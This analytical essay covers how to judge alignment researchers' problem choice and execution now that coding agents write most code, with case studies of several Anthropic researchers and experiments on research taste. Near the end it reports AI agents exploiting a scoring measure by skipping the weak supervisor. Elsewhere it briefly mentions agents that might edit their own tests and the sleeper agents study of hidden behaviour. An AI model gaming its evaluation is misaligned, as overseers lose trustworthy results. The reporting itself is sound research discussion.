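A coding agent is an AI system that can write, run and correct code by itself. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025, when its AI model Claude was writing only a few percent of the company's code. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. By September it was writing over 90 percent of code contributions, according to the company's filing to go public, which Ducellier (2026) covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. The 80 and 90 percent figures may not be comparable, since the first covers only lines that entered the company's main codebase.

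The volume of code has therefore lost most of its value as evidence of good execution. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted 49 sets of changes in two days, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that AI let people produce about four times as much, and the company suspects that even this was too high.

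Suppose that in 2023, half of strong executors and a tenth of other researchers could build a large working tool in a month. Knowing that someone had built one would multiply the odds that they were a strong executor by five, raising a 50 percent chance to 83 percent. If AI agents increase those shares to 95 and 80 percent, the same achievement raises a 50 percent chance only to 54 percent.

Speed on a well-defined task is also a weaker sign of good execution than it used to be. Hume found that by May 2025 more than half of the candidates would have scored better by leaving the whole test to Claude. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best human score within the two-hour limit. Polish has become a weaker sign too. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Agents have already carried out an entire assigned safety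 project, so a tidy result on an assigned problem may show little about the person who submitted it.

How a researcher directs and checks an agent is now the better evidence of good execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Planning decisions included which approach to take and what would count as finished. Both are part of execution when someone else has supplied the question.

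People who knew the subject got better results. After adjustment for the type and value of the task, 15 percent of sessions by apparent novices reached a success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the success rate was 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the success rate was 34 percent for people in software occupations and 29 percent for everyone else.

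An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so people who write clear instructions may have been rated higher on both. Most of the difference in success was between novices and everyone else. The study therefore supports the claim that a researcher needs a working knowledge of the subject more strongly than the claim that success with an agent can identify the very best researchers.

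Catching a wrong result still takes skill. Suppose an agent builds a detector for deceptive answers and reports 94 percent accuracy. The researcher notices that the deceptive answers in the data are longer than the honest ones, and finds that a detector using only length scores 92 percent. On answers of equal length, the original detector's accuracy falls to 61 percent. A less careful researcher would have published the 94 percent figure in a paper that looked just as polished. The later MATS interviews describe a similar difference in engineering: experienced people notice badly designed AI code and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it.

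How a researcher sets up the work also shows whether they know when not to trust an agent. A careful researcher might try the agent's analysis on data with a known answer before using it on real data, and prevent the agent from editing the tests used to check its code. The project's log may record these precautions and the results the researcher rejected.

| Sign | Before coding agents | With coding agents |
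|---|---|---|
| A large working codebase | Programming skill and persistence | Little, unless the researcher can explain and defend its design |
| Fast completion | Skill, if the quality is equal | A mixture of skill and access to good agents |
| Clean code and clear writing | Care | Little |
| Sound controls and fair baselines | Good experimental design | Still good design, though an agent may have suggested the standard ones |
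| Wrong results caught before publication | Care | Care, with more results to check |

The signs in the last two rows may also weaken. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher's next step had sent a session off course, and asked Claude what it would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's step 51 percent of the time with the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time with the best model of April 2026. These moments were picked because the human had done poorly. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time. People still had an advantage, but agents were improving at the small decisions that make up much of execution.

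### How employers have adapted

Employers have responded in opposite ways. Some keep AI out of the test. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cites an October ZipRecruiter survey of 1,500 employers, about 70 percent of which had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, Anthropic likewise tells applicants to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless told otherwise.

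Hume's team is an exception and lets candidates use AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to show what they could do with the tools they would have on the job. Hume's engineers still had to debug difficult problems, design systems and work out how to verify that they were correct, among other things, but those skills are hard to test objectively in two hours. Hume therefore replaced the realistic task with unusual programming puzzles that Claude Opus 4.5 could not solve. The puzzles came without debugging tools, so deciding which tools to build became part of the test. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and a test designed around one model's weaknesses may not last.

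Felix Rieseberg, another Anthropic manager, dropped the coding interview for his team in October 2026. According to TechSpot, he had not settled on a replacement and was looking through portfolios for small prototypes that showed taste and principled thinking. A prototype can be evidence of problem choice as well as execution, so this changes what he is selecting for.

The trading firm Jane Street has made a smaller change. In November 2026, it said in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* that it was trying out interviews with students and recent graduates on software design, checking code and working with AI. Most rounds are still traditional coding interviews without AI. MATS gave applicants to its winter 2027 empirical track one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation.

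An interview without AI may still be useful, since someone who can't write a correct analysis will struggle to notice an incorrect one. But none of these employers has published evidence on whether unassisted coding or supervised use of an agent better predicts good research.

### Work from before and after 2025

The change makes a project's date important. At Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. A large codebase from 2023 is fairly good evidence that its developers could program, while a similar one from 2026 shows that its developers could get an agent to produce it. Anthropic adopted agents early, and many researchers elsewhere will have switched later. A paper published in late 2025 may rest on code from 2024, so the evaluator should ask which tools the researcher used rather than rely on the publication date.

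Quantity and speed are meaningful only when compared with those of people who had the same tools. Someone who finished two projects in 2023 and four in 2026 doubled their output, but may have fallen behind colleagues who tripled theirs. Researchers also differ in which tools they can access. Anthropic's employees used Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, before outsiders could, so an employee's project from that period may have been fast partly because they had a better agent.

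Older work shows a researcher's own programming skill more clearly, but that skill matters less in a job where agents write the code. Someone who programmed slowly in 2022 but designed excellent experiments may now be a better hire than a faster colleague with more papers. It is harder to tell how much of the recent work to credit to the researcher, though that work is closer to what the next job requires.

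Agents may also make problem choice easier to judge. If they cut a project from six months to two, the 16 self-chosen projects needed to recognise a good chooser could take a researcher less than three years instead of eight. Many projects will still take longer than two months because of training runs and long experiments, and projects where an agent picked the question don't count toward the 16.

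## Agenda-setters and engineers in alignment: documented cases

Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage, Andy Jones and Ethan Perez have all worked at Anthropic, and each has published enough for an outsider to look for both good problem choice and good execution. Their best-documented alignment work dates from 2020 to early 2024, before coding agents wrote most of the code at any laboratory, so they and their colleagues did most of the engineering themselves. They had different jobs, resources and teams, so their records can show what each did but not who is the best researcher.

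### Chris Olah's question and the people who worked on it

Olah describes his work, known as interpretability, as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. He worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Two well-informed guides to the field differ on what kind of researcher he is. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* names him and Paul Christiano as research leads who set good, novel agendas, which it says takes strong research taste and an end-to-end understanding of alignment. In their report for MATS, Yams and colleagues call Christiano a Connector but list Olah among the Iterators, the strong experimenters.

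The two guides sort people by different criteria. Rogers-Smith asks whether a person's choice of problems directs other people's work, which is what makes someone an *agenda-setter*. Yams and colleagues ask whether a person decides what to do next from theory or from experiments. Someone can set an agenda either way, so both guides can be right about Olah.

It is also possible that yams and colleagues put Olah in the wrong group. They write that Iterators don't always have the "single-agenda fixation" of most Connectors, but Olah has pursued one agenda for years. Their warning that few people fit just one type applies even to the researchers they name. Neither guide gives a reason for its label, so an evaluator who relied on either one would be relying on Olah's reputation.

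Author lists are firmer evidence. In 2020 Olah and eight others published Circuits, a series of articles on the inner workings of image-recognition networks, in a journal he had co-founded. In 2021 Anthropic published its first interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which took a similar approach to small language models. Henighan, a colleague, lists 25 authors for it, of whom only Olah had worked on the 2020 series. In October 2023, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team published *Towards Monosemanticity*. It also has 25 authors. Five of them besides Olah had worked on the 2021 paper and another had worked on the 2020 series, but only Olah worked on all three.

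The central question therefore stayed the same while almost everyone working on it changed. One explanation is that Olah's choice of problem contributed something lasting to the results. Another is that a company's co-founder can get staff and computing power for whatever interests him.

Neel Nanda's career is some evidence against that explanation. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, described Nanda as a former Anthropic employee who had worked with Olah on "the Transformer Circuits agenda". By then he was doing independent research and producing resources for newcomers to the field. He kept working on the subject after Olah no longer had any say over his work. But he had first worked on it with Olah, so his case is weaker evidence than a stranger taking up the question would be.

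In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explains the agenda by saying that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these networks do, everybody would rush to find out how. That is a good reason to look inside neural networks, but it would fit almost any result, so it can't show whether he chose well among the agenda's many questions.

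In *Research Taste Exercises* he also warns that students who bend their ideas to please an adviser get ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality" and lose a chance to develop taste. He thinks students whose interests differ from their group's should either move to a group that shares them or adopt the current group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them. He seems to have taken the first option himself, since he kept working on the same question after changing employers, although he doesn't explain in the note why he moved.

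### The contribution statement of *Towards Monosemanticity*

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* addressed this problem in a very small model. The team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the neurons' activity using a larger number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. This is a form of dictionary learning.

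The paper's contribution statement is much more detailed than a CRediT list. Tristan Hume led an early version of the project before Tom Henighan took over as lead. Shan Carter managed the team, and Olah "provided general research guidance". The statement does not list who first proposed the question.

The statement records two decisions about direction, both outside the paragraph on leadership. Trenton Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for" sparse autoencoders as the way to do dictionary learning. This sentence is under the heading for infrastructure, tooling and core algorithmic work, where someone looking for the source of the ideas could easily miss it. The team also decided to give less attention to a rival plan, which was to train models so that few of their neurons are active at a time. Brian Chen persuaded them that this plan was less promising by producing models whose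 neurons typically fired alone and showing that these neurons still responded to unrelated things. The statement reports his experiments near the end, among the negative results.

The line about Bricken is evidence of good judgment about direction, because nobody needs to advocate a method that everyone already favours. But the method was for a problem the team already had, so choosing it counts as execution under Wei's narrow definition of taste and as taste under Nanda's broad one. Chen's experiments showed good execution, and they also led the team to move away from an unpromising line of work, which is part of problem choice. It is unclear from the statement whether Chen decided to look for a counterexample or somebody asked him to.

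The credit for execution is clearer. Bricken and Adly Templeton did most of the work to improve the algorithm and find settings that made it succeed, and their co-authors add that it is hard to convey how much work this was. Olah, though an agenda-setter, did more than supply questions. He ran early experiments on toy problems, developed one of the main types of plot, helped design measures of success, and was one of three people who drafted most of the text. This hands-on work may be why yams and colleagues thought of him as an Iterator.

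Anthropic's team chose sparse autoencoders deliberately, after working on toy problems and at least one alternative. Cunningham and colleagues were getting promising results from the same kind of method on somewhat larger models at about the same time. Their results make the choice look sound, but also suggest that the method would have reached the field without Anthropic.

Nanda then repeated the central experiment on an open-source one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. Unexpectedly, more than half of the features were active extremely rarely, and nearly all of these were the same feature, which he could not interpret. His replication is evidence that the team executed the work well, but it doesn't show who chose the problem.

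*Towards Monosemanticity* predicted that much of the interpretability agenda would now depend on solving the hard engineering problem of making its method work on the largest models. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team later said that the follow-up paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, would have been impossible without research engineers.

### Nelson Elhage

Elhage was an accomplished software engineer before working on AI. At Ksplice, he worked on a way to update the core of the Linux operating system without restarting the computer. At the payments company Stripe, he was a founding member of the project that built Sorbet, a tool that checks Ruby programs. As a personal project, he also helped create livegrep, which searches very large bodies of code almost instantly. Mozilla uses it in its code-search site.

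Personal projects are the easiest part of an engineer's record to credit to their own choice of problem, because no employer assigned them. Mozilla's use of livegrep is good evidence that Elhage and his collaborators saw a real need and met it well. It is weaker evidence of how he would choose alignment problems, because feedback in alignment comes much more slowly.

At Anthropic, Elhage was the first author of the 2021 framework paper. Henighan's list marks six of the paper's authors for central contributions, apparently with one mark for research and another for infrastructure, and only Elhage has both. The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (August 2022) introduced both guests as members of technical staff focused on interpretability. Elhage later moved to the pretraining team, which works on the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

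"Engineer" is therefore a fair description of how Elhage entered the field, but it leaves out much of what he did there. His first authorship doesn't establish that he chose the problem. The general approach predates his involvement, and the author list can't show who decided to begin with tiny, simplified language models, which was arguably the paper's most consequential decision.

### Andy Jones

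Andy Jones wrote *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) to persuade engineers to apply to Anthropic and similar organisations. He explains why Anthropic had dropped the usual division of labour, in which researchers built rough prototypes and engineers cleaned them up. Experiments on large language models need so much custom software, from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines, that even building a prototype now takes serious engineering.

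Jones backs this up with anecdotes. Two engineers are listed first on the paper about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing variants of a model's architecture, while one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs communicate. Jones also warns that engineers who apply for research posts can do badly because the employer judges them on their weaker skills.

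The post was a recruitment appeal, so Jones had a reason to make engineering sound close to research. The anecdotes are still believable. They show researchers and engineers sharing execution, including tactical decisions, but none of them is about who chooses a problem.

Better evidence of Jones's problem choice comes from a paper he wrote alone, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Earlier work had shown that the performance of large models follows regular "scaling laws", so researchers can predict it from a series of small experiments. Jones asked whether performance also changes predictably with the difficulty of the task, as well as the size of the model. He used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board, because its difficulty changes with the size of the board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns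 by playing against itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

Each increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven, and results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. Training took about 500 hours of processor time on one type of consumer graphics card, mostly on rented machines.

Jones explains in the paper that the largest experiments had become too expensive for all but a few institutions, and that a reliable way to extrapolate from small problems would let other researchers contribute. He chose Hex over chess and Go because the extra rules in those games make programs much more complicated and prone to bugs. This is a good example of choosing a problem to suit one's means, since someone without a laboratory could answer his question about very large systems. The question also meets Hamming's requirement that a problem have a reasonable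 attack.

The execution is strong as well. Jones compared his best programs with one that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they matched it. He tested his predictions on board sizes he had not used to make them, and he published the code, models and data. He also warns that the smooth results might be specific to Hex.

Jones doesn't say in the paper where the main question came from. Jones had a grant from Survival & Flourishing and thanks 17 people by name for their advice, including Jared Kaplan, who had done some of the best-known earlier work on scaling laws. Any of them could have suggested the question. But Jones also uses footnotes to credit specific suggestions, thanking Christiano for pointing out a simple model that behaves like the results and Kaplan for suggesting an extra analysis. Someone that careful would probably have credited the main question too, so "self-chosen"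 is the most likely label.

Kaplan's suggestion led to a second finding. A program can use computing power while it is training or while it is choosing a move, and Jones found that a program given ten times as much computing in training could play at the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computing during play. This trade-off later became important for language models. Much of the credit for the idea belongs to Kaplan, though Jones deserves credit for seeing that the extra work was worth doing and carrying it out.

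Jones's later work at Anthropic is harder to use as evidence of problem choice because he moved between projects as needed. He built much of the company's early infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), led its work on models that handle images as well as text, and helped train its large models. Other researchers' agendas depend on work like this. "Engineer" fits this part of his record well enough, but not the Hex paper, for which he planned the study, wrote the software, analysed the results and probably chose the question.

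### Where Ethan Perez's projects came from

Yams and colleagues call Perez the central example of an Iterator, and arguably one who has developed research taste. They credit him with major contributions to a wide range of projects. Perez's own *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* fits this description. It includes a weighted list of the qualities his strongest collaborators tend to have, which he says apply to highly experimental work on language models. He adds that researchers can succeed in different ways, so using the list as a general test of alignment researchers would go beyond what he recommends.

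In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says he picks projects in two ways. Sometimes he works top-down, starting from a problem he wants to solve and looking for an approach. Other times he works bottom-up, pursuing a technique that seems to be working and thinking about what it is useful for along the way. He also says he doesn't have "particularly strong or great alignment intuitions" and relies partly on what people around him consider important.

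His account is detailed enough to label several projects:

| Project | How it began, according to Perez | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether models know they are in training or under test | He thought of a question to put to a model, tried it, and got an interesting answer | Self-chosen, in an area others had called important |
| Safety tests written by language models | Contractors were writing the tests too slowly, so he spent a weekend getting a model to do it | Method self-chosen |
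| Using one language model to find another's faults | A colleague at DeepMind suggested a new method, which led to a new question | Negotiated |
| Sleeper agents | Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of failure to demonstrate | Negotiated, at least in part |

The project on finding faults shows how hard it can be to say whose idea something was. During an internship at DeepMind, Perez and Geoffrey Irving wanted a set of hard questions whose answers people don't know, so that they could study how to supervise models on them. Perez was searching through large collections of Google queries when a colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model. She sent him some examples after the meeting, and he thought they were excellent. The project changed direction that week, and the eventual paper was about using language models to find inputs that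 make other models misbehave. The final question combined Irving and Perez's original aim with the colleague's method. Luck was involved too, since the project might have gone on filtering Google queries without that conversation.

Perez remembered the lesson when the contractors later proved slow. He told his collaborators on a Friday that he would get models to write the safety tests that weekend, and by Sunday night he had hundreds. He had been giving this project about a fifth of his time. His main project already had some results, but he dropped it because the new one was clearly more promising. This is a good sign that he chooses problems well, although he told the story after the new project had succeeded.

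The sleeper agents project asked whether standard safety training can remove hidden bad behaviour from a model, and found that in some cases it can't. The researchers needed a *model organism*, which is a model deliberately given a particular fault. Perez says that experiments are little help in choosing the fault, because the uncertainty is about what would be worth showing to scientists or policymakers. Hubinger therefore spent a week thinking about it, which Perez says is partly how the team arrived at its design. This division of labour fits the types described by Yams and colleagues, who list Hubinger as a Connector, and it makes the project's success evidence of Hubinger's judgment at least as much as of Perez's.

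Other people also influence which ideas Perez pursues. After a day of experiments, he often sends a write-up of the results and motivation to colleagues inside and outside Anthropic, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. For larger projects, he writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. He says the most useful reply at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded, and he singles out people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for giving good feedback of this kind. Seeking such criticism is a sign of good judgment. But like a mentor's veto, it keeps some bad choices out of his published papers, so readers can't tell from them how well he would choose without those colleagues.

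Perez's two-page documents would be excellent evidence of his problem choice if he shared all of them, including those for ideas he gave up.

Perez doesn't recommend all of his method to beginners, because he thinks a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for a junior researcher without a mentor who can suggest a good direction or judge whether the researcher's own is well motivated. He also says the approach suits research with quick experiments. He counts it against a project if the cycle from one experiment to the next takes more than a day, and he considers a month of upfront work before the first result a red flag, though he allows exceptions for very good ideas. These criteria favour questions that can be answered quickly, so his record gives less evidence of how he would choose among slow ones.

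### Whether alignment lacks ideas or execution

One reader of the interview objected to Perez's choice of projects but stressed that this was not a judgment of him as a researcher. The reader, who did not know Perez well, summarized his method as starting from what seems quick and easy and paying attention to what others are talking about. The reader argued that this method would reliably produce publications people discuss, but that somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway.

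Perez accepted part of this. He wrote that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects, and that the bottom-up approach is controversial among readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. He also said he sometimes works the other way, as in the sleeper agents project. But he thinks some existing agendas are promising and understaffed, and that one person who executes quickly and well could double the good work being done on one of them. Someone who considers the existing agendas poor or already overstaffed would have reason to choose differently.

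Their disagreement is about how much a project adds to what would have happened without it. Suppose a question on a popular agenda is worth 10 units, but there is an 80 percent chance that another group would answer it just as soon. Working on it adds 2 units on average. A neglected question worth 4 units, with a 10 percent chance that someone else would answer it just as soon, adds 3.6. But if the chance of duplication on the popular question is only 50 percent, working on it adds 5 units and is the better choice. So whether Perez chose well depends partly on how many other people were able and willing to do the same experiments.

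The 2024 MATS interviews give Perez some support. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had a long backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Funders said they preferred more proposals on a few promising existing directions to many speculative new agendas. One contributor to the report on the interviews recalled that many interviewees wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

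But the people interviewed already had agendas and needed others to carry them out. Their answers show that these agendas were short of good experimenters, but not that the agendas were the right ones. One commenter on the report compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Another expected each additional person on the same line of research to add less, because those already there pick the easiest problems.

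Perez thinks the answer changes with time. When GPT-3 appeared, few alignment researchers were working on language models, and someone could learn a lot in a day by trying whatever looked interesting. He expects similar openings whenever a clearly more capable model comes out. He sees more reason to start from the problem between those releases and as safety problems become urgent. An evaluator should find out how crowded a topic was when Perez, or anyone else who works this way, began on it, because a quick experiment that could be a shrewd choice in the month after a new model's release could be redundant a year later.

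## Experiments that separate research ideas from their execution

In careers like those of Olah, Jones and Perez, the people working on good ideas tend to be good at executing them, so we can't tell from the record how other researchers would have done with the same ideas. An experimenter can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning one group's ideas to people in another group.

### Ideas assigned at random

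*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The experiment used ideas for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics including safety, bias and factual accuracy. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) wrote the rest. Forty-three researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from those topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, and nobody told them which.

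Each researcher had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a four-page paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the same ideas on paper, so each idea had scores from before and after execution:

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Before | After | Change |
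|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |

The AI ideas' overall scores fell by 1.35 points more than the human ideas' scores after execution, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). The human ideas finished 0.56 points ahead, but with one average score per idea, that lead could easily be chance (p = 0.175). It is significant only if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, and reviews of the same paper are not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas before they were executed, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

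The reviewers' comments suggest why. People who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. Six AI proposals had promised evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the executors replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

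Another possible explanation is that the AI ideas were executed less well. The people executing them spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas, and reviewers rated the resulting experiments as less sound. But reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. The experiments may have been less sound because the AI ideas were harder to test properly.

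For anyone who judges people by their proposals, the correlations are more worrying than the averages. Overall scores before and after execution had a correlation of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the ones that sounded most exciting tended to do slightly worse. The samples are small. With 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Disagreement among reviewers also pulls the correlations towards zero. A proposal's score may therefore be more useful than these results suggest, but Si and colleagues found no sign that it predicts much.

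### Separating the idea from the executor

One of the AI ideas, on how models express uncertainty, got an average overall score of 2.3 after execution. Another, on defending models against harmful prompts, got 4.8. Each idea had only one executor, so nobody can tell how much of that gap came from the ideas and how much from the executors. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the two groups' averages, but it doesn't separate idea from executor within a project. The same problem arises in the Q-model, where citations depend only on the sum of problem choice and execution.

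Suppose instead that three people had each carried out the same three ideas, with these invented scores:

| | Rosa | Sam | Tariq | Idea's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Idea 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Idea 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Person's average | 6 | 4 | 3 | |

Average scores differ by up to 3 points between people and up to 2 points between ideas, so the executor matters somewhat more in this example. If idea 1 had gone only to Tariq, idea 2 only to Sam and idea 3 only to Rosa, the scores would have been 3, 5 and 5. Idea 1 would have looked the worst even though it ties for the best, and idea 3 would have looked as good as idea 2.

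A real study could have 12 people each carry out four of 12 ideas, with each idea assigned to four people. At 103 hours per project, the 48 projects would take about 4,900 hours, not much more than the 4,400 or so that the 43 researchers spent. The experimenters would have to randomise the order of each person's projects, because people improve with practice, and keep those working on the same idea from discussing it. However, 12 ideas are too few for a good comparison of human and AI ideas. It would also be hard to find people willing to spend ten working weeks on ideas they didn't choose.

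AI agents make it much easier to execute the same idea repeatedly. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fixed the description of each method, collected several independently written programs for it, and tested them on 31 classification tasks. A program that had won selection scored about 0.4 points higher on an accuracy scale than fresh programs for the same idea, so part of its score came from the particular program rather than the idea. The effect is fragile, though, because in one version of the analysis nearly all of the advantage came from a single task.

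Another approach is to give everyone the same executor. In *rTaste* (2026), the same two AI executors carry out experiments proposed by six models, so that a weaker model's poor coding doesn't count against its ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also tests people. A human expert or an AI model describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs all the code without being told whether it is working for a person or a model. There are eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor.

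In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, 24 experts attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. Someone who reaches the baseline score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Better coding can't explain this, because everyone used the same coder. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and the scoring, and they chose tasks that give quick feedback. Their test therefore separates tactical taste from coding, both of which are part of execution, and doesn't measure problem choice.

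### How far safety researchers agree about proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked whether people who work on AI safety recognise the same proposals as good. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for four-month projects, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone from the other pair:

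| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |
| Judgments made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Two people who picked at random would agree 50 percent of the time, since the calculation leaves out ties. The paper describes 53 percent as about the same as random choice. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and agreement was only a little higher for confident judgments made before discussion. It was clearly above chance only for confident judgments made after discussion, which were fewer than one in five of the comparisons at that stage. The 68 percent figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so it could be off by ten points or more.

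The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew the two scores separately, sometimes from different people. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent. Both figures apply only to pairs selected for a clear difference, not to arbitrary pairs of proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark partly measures how well others agree with that person.

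The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. Chance is again 50 percent, and with 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent nineteen times out of twenty. The model scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

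Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one had misread the proposal, in 9 percent one didn't know of relevant earlier work, and in 11 percent the text was confusing or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. Careful reading and a short conversation can settle many such disagreements. But in 23 percent of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 percent they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. People with different views of what future AI will be like can read a proposal equally carefully and still rank it differently.

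Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and every reader has the same independent chance of spotting it. For two readers to agree 53 percent of the time, that chance must be about 62 percent, and a majority of five such readers would be right about 72 percent of the time. Real readers also share errors, such as a field-wide habit of overrating one kind of project. A larger panel doesn't remove these errors, which lead readers to agree on the wrong proposal.

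Readers may agree more about proposals from real applicants. The model wrote 80 proposals per question, and the experimenters kept only three after several rounds of filtering. Nearly three quarters of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3, so many of the proposals were probably close in quality. Real applications usually vary more, so the best and worst should be easier to tell apart.

### Anthropic's tests of AI research judgment

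In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors, AI agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23 percent. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, rather than searching freely for new ideas. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, with the code for those methods and unlimited submissions to a scoring service. The two percentages therefore don't compare how good people and agents are at having ideas.

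Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company chose a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The agents sometimes exploited that measure. On mathematics questions, for example, one found that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the weak supervisor. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

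The agents' best method closed 94 percent of the gap on mathematics tasks they had not worked on, but only 47 percent on coding tasks. Their second-best method closed 75 percent on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise.

One comparison within the project does provide evidence about the effect of direction. The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. With these suggestions, the agents reached more than four times the human figure. Without them, agents of the same kind soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human figure. Both conditions used the same problem and the same kind of agent, so the suggestions probably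 made the difference. They may have helped by leading the agents to try different ideas rather than by pointing to especially good ones, and the comparison involved only one team of agents in each condition.

Anthropic also suggests that trying enough ideas might make up for a lack of taste. Someone who tries ten ideas, each with a 25 percent chance of working, has a 94 percent chance of at least one success. An agent that tries 150 ideas, each with only a 2 percent chance, has a 95 percent chance. It is therefore hard to treat a success as evidence of good judgment without knowing how many attempts came before it. People can now run searches like this too.

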